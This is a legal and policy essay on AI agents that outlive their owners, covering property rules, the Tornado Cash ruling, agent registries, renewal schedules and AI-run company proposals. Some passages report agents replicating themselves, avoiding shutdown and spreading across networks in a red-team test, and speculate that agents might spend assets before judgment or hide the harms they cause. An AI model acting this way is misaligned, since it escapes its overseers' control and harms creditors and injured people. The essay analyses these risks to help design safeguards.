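Fagan's criticism of default state ownership fits the UK rules fairly well, since the Crown can own an agent for years without doing anything with it. But those rules also keep strangers from taking the agent's wallet before creditors can have the company restored. Fagan suggests that an agent might be open to the first taker after its original company dissolves. That seems wrong for most dissolved companies, because a public register still identifies them and the law already determines who gets their property.

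First possession also leaves open what happens to the agent's old debts. Suppose nobody can trace the agent to the trader, and it has the same $40,000 and faces the same $102,000 in claims. If its captor takes on the claims, he loses $62,000, so nobody will capture it without a bounty larger than that. If he takes the agent without the claims, he gains $40,000 that could have gone to the supplier and the customer.

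Paying the captor a reward, like the one salvage law grants to people who rescue ships, would work better than giving him the agent. With a 10% reward, he would receive $4,000, leaving $31,765 for the customer and $4,235 for the supplier.

A captor also can't easily tell an orphaned agent from one whose owner is on vacation. Fagan acknowledges that hosting contracts and anti-hacking law forbid such captures, and would change them to allow it. Lawmakers who made that change should at least require public notice and a waiting period, or bounty hunters will have a reason to break into agents whose owners are alive.

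### Domestic, wild or feral

Hu and Fangting compare an agent that has lost its principal to a feral animal, which belongs to a domesticated species but lives outside human control. Such animals can do great harm even when nothing is wrong with them. Free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States, using abilities people once found useful.

The comparison matters because the law assigns responsibility for an animal partly by its class. If the trader's agent is domestic, it belongs to her estate, the first place to seek compensation for the April injury. If it is wild, nobody owns it until someone captures it. At common law, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does, so capturing the agent would be risky. If it is feral, the answer depends on what legislators choose. The United States protects mustangs but tries to eradicate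 feral pigs. Hu and Fangting conclude that harms by feral animals are "nobody's", though a person who carelessly turned one loose might still be liable.

Several proposed policies are based on wildlife law. Rules against abandonment would keep a named person responsible for each agent, and capture rules would let someone take over an agent that had no such person. Where nobody can shut an agent down, companies could quarantine it, for example by freezing the digital dollars it holds. Some people might argue that certain agents should be left alone.

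The trader's agent, however, doesn't fit the feral class. It is more like a stray cow than a feral pig. A cow that wanders off still belongs to the farmer, or to his estate if he dies. The agent's behavior may drift after the trader's death, but that doesn't change who inherited the wallet.

The law treats captured wild animals differently. In *Mullett v. Bradley* (1898), a New York court held that a man lost ownership of a sea lion once it had escaped and regained its natural liberty. Fagan uses the case to argue that an agent that is hard to trace may eventually belong to whoever captures it. But unlike a sea lion, an agent may have creditors or hold other people's money. It may also have left a working copy on another server, so its captor might not have the only one.

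Hu and Fangting identify two other problems with their comparison. A state can kill a feral animal as a last resort, but it may be unable to shut down software on a blockchain that nobody can change. And one such agent, with no owner and no natural lifespan, would be enough for the category to exist.

### Tornado Cash

A US appeals court has considered whether software that nobody can change is property. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. Users deposit cryptocurrency in a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different wallet, which hides the connection between the two wallets. In 2020, more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that permanently removed the developers' control over at least 20 of the contracts, including the pools.

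North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash's pools to launder stolen money. In 2022, the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, barring Americans from dealing with it. Six users sued, including one who had wanted to donate anonymously to Ukraine.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that OFAC had exceeded its authority. The sanctions statute allows the government to block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest, and the court read property to mean something "capable of being owned". Nobody could change or delete the pool contracts or stop anyone from using them, so the court concluded that they were not property.

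The Treasury also argued that the programs were contracts or services. The court replied that a contract needs a second party and that these programs were tools for providing a service. The lower court had compared them to a vending machine, but unlike these programs, a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on March 21, 2025 (US Department of the Treasury, *Notice*, 2025). It argued that this left the lower court nothing to decide (Paul Hastings, *A Whirlwind of Change*), but the users wanted a judgment. In April, the judge found the designation unlawful and barred the government from enforcing it (MLex, *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules*, 2025). The developer Roman Semenov stayed on the sanctions list (DeFi Education Fund, *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*).

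### Agents that somebody can still control

The court decided *Van Loon* by interpreting one word in a sanctions statute, so the ruling doesn't settle who inherits an agent or who pays for the harm it does. The court also left open whether Tornado Cash was an entity that OFAC could sanction. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the ruling probably doesn't cover a DAO that keeps some control over its software. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* adds that developers who make a DAO's contracts upgradeable may bring them back under OFAC's authority.

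The ruling clearly does not apply to the trader's agent, because its host, its model provider and anyone with the wallet key can still control part of it. An agent that keeps its key in sealed hardware comes closer, but whoever runs the hardware can still unplug it, much as the owner of the vending machine can.

A harder case is an agent that keeps its money in an unchangeable smart contract and runs its model on ordinary servers. The servers are plainly property, but the contract's code might not be under *Van Loon*. A court would have to consider each part separately, and the person who owns the servers may have no right to the money.

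A lost key may be found, so losing it does not remove control for good. If the only copy of the trader's wallet key is on a drive in a landfill, nobody can spend the $40,000 today, but whoever finds the drive could. The heirs still own the money, just as they would own a ring she had dropped in a lake.

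## Registering agents and tying them to a living principal

On March 5, the supplier had no way to check whose agent was ordering stock or whether that person was still alive. Several proposals would fix this by registering agents, as most countries register companies and cars. A register can easily show who answered for an agent in February, but keeping the entry accurate after March 1 is much harder. A good test of any scheme is therefore what happens on the day the principal dies or dissolves.

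### The life of an entry

Suppose the trader had registered her agent. She proves who she is, perhaps with a national digital ID, and the registry links the agent to her. The entry records what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when its permission expires. It could also name a backup who may pause the agent if she can't. The registry then issues a credential, a signed digital record that the agent shows to the businesses it deals with.

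When the agent places an order, the supplier's software checks that the credential is genuine, covers the order and is still valid. The trader renews the credential from time to time by confirming that she still answers for the agent. If she sells the business, she transfers the entry to the buyer, who also has to prove his identity. If the agent misbehaves, she revokes the credential, and suppliers should then refuse it.

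After her death, the supplier's check still succeeds because the registry entry hasn't changed. Nobody can transfer the entry without authority over her estate, and nobody will ask the registry to revoke it without knowing that the agent exists. But a credential that she has to renew regularly will stop working when she misses a renewal, whether or not anyone reports her death.

That holds only if renewal requires something the agent can't do. The trader's agent reads her email, so it could click a confirmation link. An automatic card payment could continue after her death, as payments on the dead man's bills in Valencia did. It would be much harder for the agent, or a former assistant with her password, to supply a fingerprint or face scan on her own phone.

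A living person can also renew an entry for a principal that no longer exists. In the company version of the example, the trader survives the dissolution and might keep confirming each month out of habit, so the registry must also check a company's entry automatically against the companies register. With daily checks, it would suspend the agent by March 2. A family trust usually isn't on any such register, so its entry should name the trustee and her successor. For a DAO, some person or company would have to agree to answer for the agent. If its members had all stopped taking part, probably no one would agree and the entry would lapse.

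### From agent IDs to registration laws

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Such an identifier shows that an agent took part in a transaction, but not necessarily who answers for it. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, has argued for registering both the most capable AI models and autonomous agents.

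Kevin Werbach's *Agents, Inc.* (2026) proposes three levels of registration, which Blycha and colleagues summarize. Basic registration gives the agent a unique number. The standard level also records its function, its access to data, its degree of autonomy and the person or company responsible for it, in return for some legal protection. Full registration adds a surety bond and a procedure for settling disputes. The bond would help the injured customer most, because the surety still has to pay after the trader dies. Under proposals to build a company around an agent, such as the A-corp and the AIC, a company filing would serve some of the same purposes as registration.

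In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in 2026. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the bill covers consumer agents and would require documented, limited and revocable authorization from the user, as well as records of what the agent does. Under the bill, a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would also have to identify standards that agents can follow when they prove who they are to online platforms. The article does not list registration among the bill's requirements. The user's right to revoke authorization would not help on March 1, because the only person who could use it has just died.

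The European Union's AI Act contains a narrow registration duty. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, providers must register themselves and each such system in an EU database before putting it on the market. Blycha and colleagues think most agents probably fall outside this duty. An agent that resells headphones almost certainly does. Even when the duty applies, the entry identifies the provider, so it would not reveal that a user had died.

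Other governments are at an earlier stage. According to Blycha and colleagues, Estonia is testing ID codes for AI, and Singapore is considering whether to track agents with a version of the internet's domain-name system and whether it needs a national registry. In October 2026, Vietnam's National Assembly received a draft law that would give software an electronic identity linked to its owner or lawful manager.

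### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues have designed the most detailed scheme so far, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which they published in November 2026. They want registration to be a condition of doing business, as it is for companies. They expect this to deal with agents whose owners have died or dissolved, because an agent with no identified person behind it could not enter the lawful economy. But the trader's agent would already be in it, because she would have registered it while she was alive.

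AULA keeps two sets of records. The public registry shows that an agent is registered, that an identified person stands behind it and that nobody has revoked it. It holds no names, prices or contract terms. The registrar knows the name of the person behind each agent and discloses it as the law provides. A separate system, called the control plane, holds the full record, including a "Genesis Contract" that states who created the agent and on what authority, and a mandate that states what the agent may do.

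Before the agent acts, a program outside the model compares the proposed act with those documents. Blycha and colleagues call this program the legal interlock. It can allow the act, refuse it, send it to the responsible person or pass it to the control plane for a decision. Each participating business runs its own interlock and turns away agents that can't show a valid credential.

The registry would reject an entry with an ambiguous owner. This keeps out an agent set up to act only for itself, but it helps less when an owner dies, since the trader's entry was clear when she made it. A change in legal status can lead to revocation, but the system must first receive notice of the change.

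AULA's credentials expire, which limits how long a revoked agent can keep trading with a supplier that hasn't learned of the revocation. A supplier can miss a revocation because it can check a stored copy of the public record without contacting the registry each time.

AULA also allows a call-home clause, which requires the agent to contact the control plane at set times or in set circumstances. Blycha and colleagues write that an agent cut off from its principal loses its authority when its credential expires or it fails to call home as required. The clause works after a death only if a person has to answer, because an agent can call home by itself, as the trader's agent would have done all spring. In one of their examples, an agent must call five times a day for the number of movie tickets to buy, and buys none if nobody answers. If a living person has to answer those calls, this version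 passes the test within a day.

Approval limits work even faster. With a $2,000 limit like the one for a trustee's agent, the interlock would have held the March 5 order for the trader's approval. But it would have allowed a series of $1,900 orders, so the mandate would also need a monthly limit.

Revocation in AULA also covers helper agents, because it invalidates every credential derived from the original. The system records when the agent's legal authority ended and when the agent actually stopped, which would be useful in a dispute over an order placed between those two times. If a sudden stop would cause heavy losses, the parties can also agree in advance on notice periods, or narrow what the agent may do instead of cutting it off.

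A register would also change who bears the loss. Blycha and colleagues argue that a supplier who had agreed to check credentials, but went ahead after a failed check, would struggle to show that it reasonably relied on the agent's authority. They add that legislation would be needed for a revocation on the registry to count as notice to anyone who had not agreed to check. The same reasoning helps the supplier while the credential is valid. A new supplier on March 5 had little basis for claiming apparent authority, but its claim against the estate would be much stronger if it had found a current entry in which the trader declared that the agent could buy stock for her. Registration therefore moves some of the risk from suppliers to the estate for the period between her death and the expiry date.

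How well AULA would work is unknown. Blycha and colleagues say it prevents certain failures, but they describe these statements as design claims and have not yet published results from a simulation that compares it with existing controls. The company Nooriam developed AULA's two open protocols and maintains them for now, so a government that adopted them would at first depend on Nooriam to update them.

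### When nobody can issue the ID

Reid and colleagues explain why a registry like this may be hard to build. Within one company, the employer can give every agent an ID. Companies that share a platform can agree on a common system. On the open internet, no organization has the standing to issue IDs to every agent. A commercial platform can identify its own agents but has no reason to identify anyone else's, and an agent on someone's own computer may have no issuer at all. Voluntary standards cover only the people who adopt them.

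Their report describes agents that outlive the task they were given as a form of "rogue replication". An agent that could copy itself, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown might leave copies running after the organization thought it had shut everything down. Reid and colleagues note that the copies' actions would still be attributable to that organization, even though nobody was supervising them. If the organization has since dissolved, tracing the copies back to it may do little to help the people they harm.

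One proposal would limit an agent's spending, computing power and number of copies, and use a model that isn't capable enough to replicate. A spending limit can still work after the principal is gone if the agent can't raise it and a bank or host enforces it. To address the wider problem of identity, the same proposal would bind each agent to a verified person who can hold only one root credential.

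Reid and colleagues identify gaps that neither companies nor voluntary groups can close, but they make no policy recommendations and leave lawmakers to decide whether to intervene. According to Blycha and colleagues, they also leave lawmakers and legal scholars to decide whether an agent that has outlived its principal should become a legal person. The conclusion about standing is probably the most useful one for legislators. If no private body can require every agent to have an ID, a law could at least require marketplaces and payment firms to ask for one.

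### Sponsors, payment limits and blockchain entries

Some systems already tie an agent to a person or a wallet. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a service for managing the agents inside an organization, requires each agent to have a human sponsor. If the sponsor dies, the company can appoint someone else or disable the agent. The company should make the role pass automatically to the sponsor's manager when the payroll department records that the sponsor has left, since a dead sponsor is only slightly better than none. A sole trader has no manager, so her registry entry needs to name a backup. The backup should be able to pause the agent but not trade with it, because a friend might accept that limited job, while few people would agree to run a stranger's reselling business.

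Naming a sponsor for an agent doesn't solve the problem that arises when a company dissolves. Blycha and colleagues point out that "sponsor" is an operational label and does not by itself identify the legal person who answers for the agent. A sponsor, like a director, may also not know that the company has been struck off.

Under the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, a user signs a digital instruction, called a mandate, that lets others verify what she agreed to buy and can include a price limit and an expiry date. If the trader had signed one on February 20 that let the agent spend up to $5,000 on stock by March 20, her death would not have canceled it, but her estate could have lost at most $5,000 through it, and nothing after March 20. Mandates suit retail purchases better than trade accounts, however. This one would not have prevented the March 5 order, because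 the supplier shipped on credit and no payment took place that day.

Card companies are also starting to identify agents. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent rather than the cardholder made a purchase. That would be a useful warning sign if the bank already knew the cardholder had died.

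ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Hu and Fangting describe its three registries, which cover an agent's identity, its reputation and the validation of its work. The registries let an agent keep the same identity and track record across services. But the owner of an entry is a wallet address, and nobody has to prove that a living person controls it. If the trader died, her agent would keep its identity and reputation, and a new supplier might give it credit because of its record of paid orders.

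### An inheritance standard dated 2035

ERC-42424, a fictional Ethereum standard in Hu and Fangting's design project, would require every agent to have a human owner or a community that governs it. The owner names an heir, whom she can change at any time. Once the system accepts proof of her death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes to a shared commons. The same process applies if the owner loses control of her wallet or if a DAO can no longer gather enough votes to make decisions.

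The fiction borrows from a real proposal, ERC-7878, which lets the owner of a digital token record a will and appoint executors. The token passes to the heir after an announcement of the death and a waiting period. A token does nothing during that wait, but an agent under ERC-42424 keeps trading. The trader's brother might become the agent's owner in late April and find that it had ordered $12,000 of stock and injured a customer in the meantime. So ERC-42424 handles the owner's death badly, even though it is the only one of these schemes written for that event. It would work better if the agent had to pause at the first credible report of the death and stay paused until the heir accepted the agent.

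Someone who stands to gain could falsely report that a living owner has died, or suppress a true report to keep receiving the profits. Hu and Fangting consider requiring several independent witnesses, letting the supposedly dead owner object, and delaying the transfer. They observe that each safeguard adds an institution to a system whose designers wanted to avoid them. The standard also cannot bind agents whose developers ignore it, and it leaves open what happens if the heir refuses.

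These problems are easier to manage if stopping an agent and inheriting it are separate steps. A missed renewal can stop the agent without any proof of death, and a thief who falsely reports a death gains nothing if the report only pauses the agent. Transferring control to an heir can wait for a court document, as it does with a bank account.

| System | On the day the principal dies | What can stop the agent later |
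|---|---|---|
| AULA | Routine acts continue; acts that need her approval wait | Revocation, or expiry if only she can renew |
| Entra Agent ID | A company's agent continues when its sponsor dies | The company disables it |
| Payment mandate | Payments within the limit continue | The expiry date or the spending limit |
| ERC-8004 | The agent's entry stays the same | Whoever has the owner's wallet key, if they find the agent |
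| ERC-42424 | The agent continues while the heir decides | The new owner |

### What a 30-day renewal would have changed

Suppose the trader has to renew her agent's credential every 30 days with her phone, and she last did so on February 14. Her accountant is the backup. The supplier and the marketplace both refuse agents without a valid credential.

| Date | What happened | With 30-day renewal |
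|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The trader dies | The same; the credential is valid until March 16 |
| March 5 | The agent orders $12,000 of stock | The same |
| March 9 | The agent keeps trading | The registry sends a reminder to the trader and her accountant |
| March 16 | The agent keeps trading | The credential expires, and the supplier and marketplace refuse the agent |
| April 10 | The agent sells the faulty item | The marketplace has suspended the listing, so there is no sale |
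| April 20 | A court appoints the personal representative | The accountant tells him about the agent |
| May 15 | He finds the agent | He already knows about it |
| June 1 | He stops the agent | He has already closed its accounts |

The agent trades for 15 days after the death instead of 92. The estate faces a claim for $12,000 instead of claims for $102,000, so it can pay in full. After $8,000 of funeral and administration costs, the heirs receive $30,000 and the stock, whereas in the original version they receive nothing.

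The March 5 order still goes through, because the credential had 15 days left when she died. With a 30-day period, renewal would have blocked an order four days after the death only if the credential had less than four days left, and the chance of that is about 13%. A shorter period would block such orders more often but cause more accidental shutdowns. The next table assumes that the trader always renews on the last day, that she is equally likely to die at any point in the cycle and that, while alive, she misses one renewal in a hundred.

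| Renewal every | Chance of blocking the March 5 order | Chance of blocking the April 10 sale | Accidental shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 100% | 100% | Almost 4 a year |
| 7 days | 57% | 100% | 1 every 2 years |
| 30 days | 13% | 100% | 1 every 8 years |
| 90 days | 4% | 44% | 1 every 25 years |

A 30-day renewal period seems a reasonable compromise for an agent like this one, particularly if orders above a set limit need approval. An agent that trades on credit or sells products that can hurt people might need weekly renewal, while one that only reorders printer paper could probably be renewed every 90 days.

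### False shutdowns, privacy and cost

Most owners who missed a renewal would still be alive. If three in a thousand owners die each year and each living owner misses one monthly renewal in a hundred, the registry would see about 40 false alarms for every death. An owner might be in the hospital, be on a long flight, or have lost her phone. This is a strong reason to pause the agent rather than delete it, and to let the owner restart it in a minute or two.

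A grace period would also help, but the agent should not keep its full powers during it. If the trader had renewed her credential on the day she died, it would have expired on March 31, and a 10-day grace period with full powers would have let the agent keep trading until April 10, the day of the faulty sale. Limiting the agent to shipping paid orders that somebody had checked would be safer.

Agents with living owners could also lose their authority if the registry or the control plane goes offline. To prevent this, AULA lets an agent work for a limited time from a stored copy of its rules. A longer time limit makes outages less disruptive, but it also means an agent can keep acting for longer after somebody has revoked its authority.

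Privacy is another objection, since a public list of people and their agents would interest burglars, competitors and advertisers. AULA leaves names out and lets people search only for a particular agent. That protects the trader while she is alive, but after her death her personal representative can't search her name to find out what she left running. He should be able to get a list of her agents from the registrar by showing proof of his appointment. He could then have known about the agent on April 20 even if she had named no backup.

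The time an owner spends on renewals depends on how many times she has to confirm. Security researchers looking at Moltbook, a social network for agents, could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues, or around 88 agents per person. At two minutes per agent, monthly renewals would take almost three hours a month. But the registry mainly needs to know whether the owner is alive, so one monthly confirmation could cover all her agents and take about 24 minutes a year. Checking what the agents have been doing would take longer, though a sensible owner would want to do that anyway.

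### Agents outside the register

The most serious objection is that a register does nothing about agents that aren't on it, or about businesses that don't check it. An expired credential doesn't freeze the trader's wallet or switch off her server. Her agent could keep contacting suppliers after March 16, and if ten suppliers each had a 10% chance of not checking, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would accept its order. Even if every supplier refused, the agent could spend another $1,848 on computing by June 1, at $1 an hour.

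Copies are even harder to control. Blycha and colleagues cite a simplified test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials, after the researchers had made breaking in trivially easy. AULA requires an agent to register each copy before the copy acts. A copy running on hardware outside the system can ignore that rule, and the only defense is for other businesses to refuse to deal with it.

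Blycha and colleagues reply that the benefit grows with the share of agents that people register, and that any business can start refusing unregistered agents without waiting for a law. They report that a few banks have already begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because the banks can't tell what the customer authorized.

Starting with the businesses that many agents have to use would also help. The trader's agent could choose among hundreds of suppliers, but it sold through one marketplace, and that marketplace's check alone would have prevented the April 10 sale. An agent that sells through its own website and takes payment directly into a cryptocurrency wallet may never face such a check.

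## Giving agents a company or legal personhood

A register ties an agent to a person who answers for it. Other proposals would give the agent, or a company built around it, a legal existence that continues after that person dies. Under some of these proposals, the supplier could still have invoiced a customer on March 5, four days after the trader's death.

Only legal persons can sign contracts or file lawsuits. Gervais and Nay (2023) divide them into humans and artificial persons, such as corporations. According to Blycha and colleagues, no AI system has yet become a legal person. The proposals differ in who would own the trader's $40,000. If the software were a full legal person, it would own the money itself. If it ran a company, the company would own the money. That company could have a human owner, or it could have no members and therefore no owner.

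### Making the software a person

*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee, 2024) argues that an AI with self-awareness, agency and its own kind of intelligence would be a person in fact. The law could then recognize it, as it once recognized business firms, and it could serve as a director, partner or member of a company. But an AI wouldn't have to be self-aware to become a legal person. Legislatures made railway companies legal persons because it was useful for them to own property and be sued, and they could do the same for software.

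Blycha and colleagues think legal personhood for agents is possible but problematic, because the most important feature of personhood is that courts can enforce consequences against a person who breaks an obligation. Companies meet that test because people stand behind them, but a fine works on software only while the software has money. If the trader's agent were a person, the supplier could sue it directly without having to establish whose order it was. But the injured customer's $90,000 claim would be more than twice the $40,000 the agent owned. The trader's heirs would also lose that $40,000, because it would have belonged to the agent and not to her.

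*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) separates natural persons, whose basic rights no state may revoke, from corporate persons, which states create and can dissolve. On that basis, it concludes that AI-run companies already have an off-switch. Dissolution ends the company but doesn't shut down the server running its software, so in the company version of the example, the agent places its order four days after the company dissolves.

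### Electronic persons and state bans

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund to pay for the damage. More than 150 specialists signed an open letter against electronic personhood in 2018, partly because they thought it would let manufacturers escape liability. The Commission never proposed it. A group of experts advising the Commission concluded in 2019 that existing people and organizations could be held responsible for nearly all such harm, and in 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems have no legal personality.

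Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, animals and parts of the natural environment. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, counts at least four US states with bans on AI personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further, barring AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's manager or director. It would make the owner or user responsible for harm an AI causes, but that would do little for victims if the owner has died and left too little money to pay them.

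Polling suggests that the public supports these bans. In *Should AIs be people too*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI personhood, cites a June 2026 survey in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always remain a tool under human control, while 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood.

A ban on legal personhood for AI doesn't stop an ordinary company from letting software make all its decisions. Even Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers might not apply to a company formed outside Ohio, because American states usually leave a company's internal management to the state that chartered it.

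### Companies with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in 2014 and 2015 that US law might already let an AI agent control a company that nobody owns. The founder forms an LLC as its only member (owner), signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever the agent decides, and then withdraws. The company would still be a legal person with its own property, and the agent would control it without being a legal person itself.

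The main obstacle is a rule in the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted. Under section 701, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But this rule isn't on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement can't change, so Bayern concluded that the founder could override it in the agreement. He also described a fallback in which two LLCs become each other's only member, so neither is ever without one.

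Matthew Scherer rejected this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He thought courts would be unlikely to let an LLC continue indefinitely without members, because legislatures wrote these statutes for companies that have them. The act's definitions support him, because they describe an operating agreement as an agreement of the members. It would be strange for such an agreement to keep a company in existence after the last member had left. No court appears to have decided the point.

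In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's reading but warned that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to imprison is an advantage. He doubted that governments could stop such companies. States compete for chartering fees and don't know who controls the companies they charter, and a company can avoid one state's rules by moving to another.

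The 90-day rule also applies to an ordinary LLC whose only member dies. If the trader had owned such an LLC, it would have dissolved on May 30 unless her successors had admitted a new member first. In the example, the personal representative stops the agent two days later, so the supplier and the customer would have been dealing with an existing company for almost the whole period.

Some legislatures have deliberately moved toward allowing companies like Bayern's. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) noted that several US states had changed their laws to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through code. Wyoming, for example, lets a DAO register as an LLC that an algorithm manages. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a student clinic's plan for a DAO LLC of this kind, with an AI that would generate inventions. A Wyoming DAO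 dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no actions for a year, but an orphaned agent could prevent this by ordering stock every week.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent his country's Congress a bill in May 2026 to allow companies operated by AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). These "non-human corporations" could have shareholders but wouldn't need any. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that even the most autonomous version needs a human legal representative to sign where the law requires a person. It also needs a human promoter, who has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. If the promoter died, her estate would presumably owe those early debts, but probably not the price of inventory the agent ordered two years later.

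### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company run by AI agents but owned by humans. The paper starts from the difficulty of telling agents apart. In its opening example, set in 2030, a user lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of the agents has routed his traffic through a defense contractor's network. Nobody can say which agent did it or who was in charge of that agent.

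Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity connects each thing an agent does to a human principal, much as banks must know who their customers are. Thick identity sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with stable goals, so that the law can reward or punish the right one. They think thin identity isn't enough because the human may be dead, out of reach or unable to pay, and even a careful living owner can't watch every decision. They compare the agent to a store employee who commits a crime of his own. The law may sometimes hold the store liable, but it must also be able to punish the employee.

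An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each would have a unique digital certificate, and only acts made with that certificate would count as the A-corp's. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other agents. To solve the thin identity problem, the law would require identifiable human owners, who could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

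Thick identity is supposed to emerge from incentives. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp holds both. Its AI manager therefore has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, and to avoid damages that would use up the company's money. A-corps whose managers choose badly would run out of money and disappear. This argument doesn't require AI systems to be conscious or to care about the law.

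Liability gives an A-corp enough reason to be careful only if it has enough to lose. Suppose a safety check costs $5,000 and would remove a 10% chance of a $90,000 injury. The check would prevent $9,000 in expected harm, but an A-corp with only $40,000 would save just $4,000 in expected losses, so it would skip the check. The incentive gets worse after the injury, because an agent that expects to lose everything in court has a reason to spend the money on its goal first.

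Selection may also favor traits that have little to do with obeying the law. Agents on Spore.fun, which funded themselves by issuing coins, failed for lack of money and attention. An A-corp that successfully hid the injuries it caused might outlast one that paid compensation for them.

Arbel and colleagues nevertheless use LoPucki's argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He would ban businesses run by algorithms, while they think A-corps are the way to make such businesses accountable. To keep A-corps from moving to lax jurisdictions, they would set requirements for access to things agents need, such as US markets and computing power.

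If the trader had owned an A-corp, her heirs would presumably have inherited it. The certificate would have kept working after her death, and the March 5 order would have been the A-corp's own debt. Her death would not have affected the supplier as long as the A-corp could pay.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's version of an agent-run company is further along. The Delaware General Assembly's draft bill of June 2, 2026, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), has two chapters. One would set up a regulatory sandbox, a temporary test under state supervision. The other would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage and a single member would own.

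The two chapters don't quite match. The company chapter allows the member to be an individual, but only an entity organized in Delaware can apply to the sandbox, and the draft says an entity "does not include an individual". A sole trader would therefore have to form an LLC first and have the LLC own the AIC. The sandbox chapter also limits tests to counterparties, which it defines as entities. If that is read literally, a sandbox AIC couldn't sell the faulty item to an individual customer.

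Those limits might not last, because Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez wants to move the company chapter into ordinary law if the test goes well, according to Spotlight Delaware. The rules for individual members would matter then, so suppose the chapter has become ordinary law and the trader owns the reselling business through an AIC.

### Capital and the liability shield

An AIC has to be "adequately capitalized". It must be able to continue in business, pay its debts as they fall due, and have enough capital for the kind of business it does. Its assets must exceed its debts, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or very safe short-term securities. Under the draft, the Secretary of State would set the minimum. The trader's cryptocurrency probably wouldn't count as cash, so she would have to move some of the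 $40,000 into a bank account.

Section 81-303 protects the member from the AIC's debts. It also blocks claims that the AIC was merely the member's tool or agent, provided the AIC was adequately capitalized when the act occurred. The member is still liable if she used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if she let it do business that she should have known was outside its stated purpose. A violation counts as willful even if she didn't know, but should have known, that the law prohibited what she did. Section 81-302 still allows claims against her for her own conduct, such as setting the agent up carelessly.

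The timing of the capital test helps the member. Suppose the minimum is $10,000. Just before the April 10 sale, the AIC has $40,000 in the bank and owes the supplier $12,000. Leaving aside the stock, it needs more than $22,000 to cover the debt and the minimum, so it passes. The customer could reply that $40,000 was never enough for a business whose products can injure people. If that argument fails, the shield still protects the member, even though the injury will cost more than the company has.

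Another provision may remove much of that protection. Under section 81-402, the member must add capital whenever the AIC needs it to remain adequately capitalized, and section 81-403 lets creditors enforce that duty. After the injury, the AIC owes $102,000 and would need more than $112,000. A living member would have to add more than $72,000, which is enough to pay both claims. The draft doesn't explain how this duty fits with the member's intended protection from the company's debts.

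The duty to add capital works less well if the member has died. Section 81-403 says that a member's "inability to perform" doesn't excuse a contribution she owes. If the AIC had been $20,000 short on March 1, creditors could probably have claimed that amount from the trader's estate. But it wasn't short then, and both debts arose after her membership had ended, so her estate would argue that she had owed nothing. In the sandbox, the duty would fall on her LLC, so creditors couldn't reach her other property in any case.

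### What the company knows and intends

Section 81-103 addresses whose notice counts, a question that causes trouble when a court applies agency law to software. It presumes that the AI agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. If the trader's sister emailed on March 3 to report the death and the agent processed the message, the AIC is presumed to know that its only member is dead.

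The section also presumes that an agent intended whatever it did and any consequences an ordinary prudent person could have foreseen. This would help the customer if the agent had received the manufacturer's recall notice on April 2, because she wouldn't have to search its logs for evidence of what it understood. The AIC could still try to rebut the presumption.

The phrase "can derive" may be too broad. A model trained on much of the public internet could arguably derive almost any published fact, including an old recall notice that nobody sent to the business. The presumptions also apply only to the agent and its company, so they make the claim against the AIC easier to prove but give the customer no one else to collect from.

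### When the member dies

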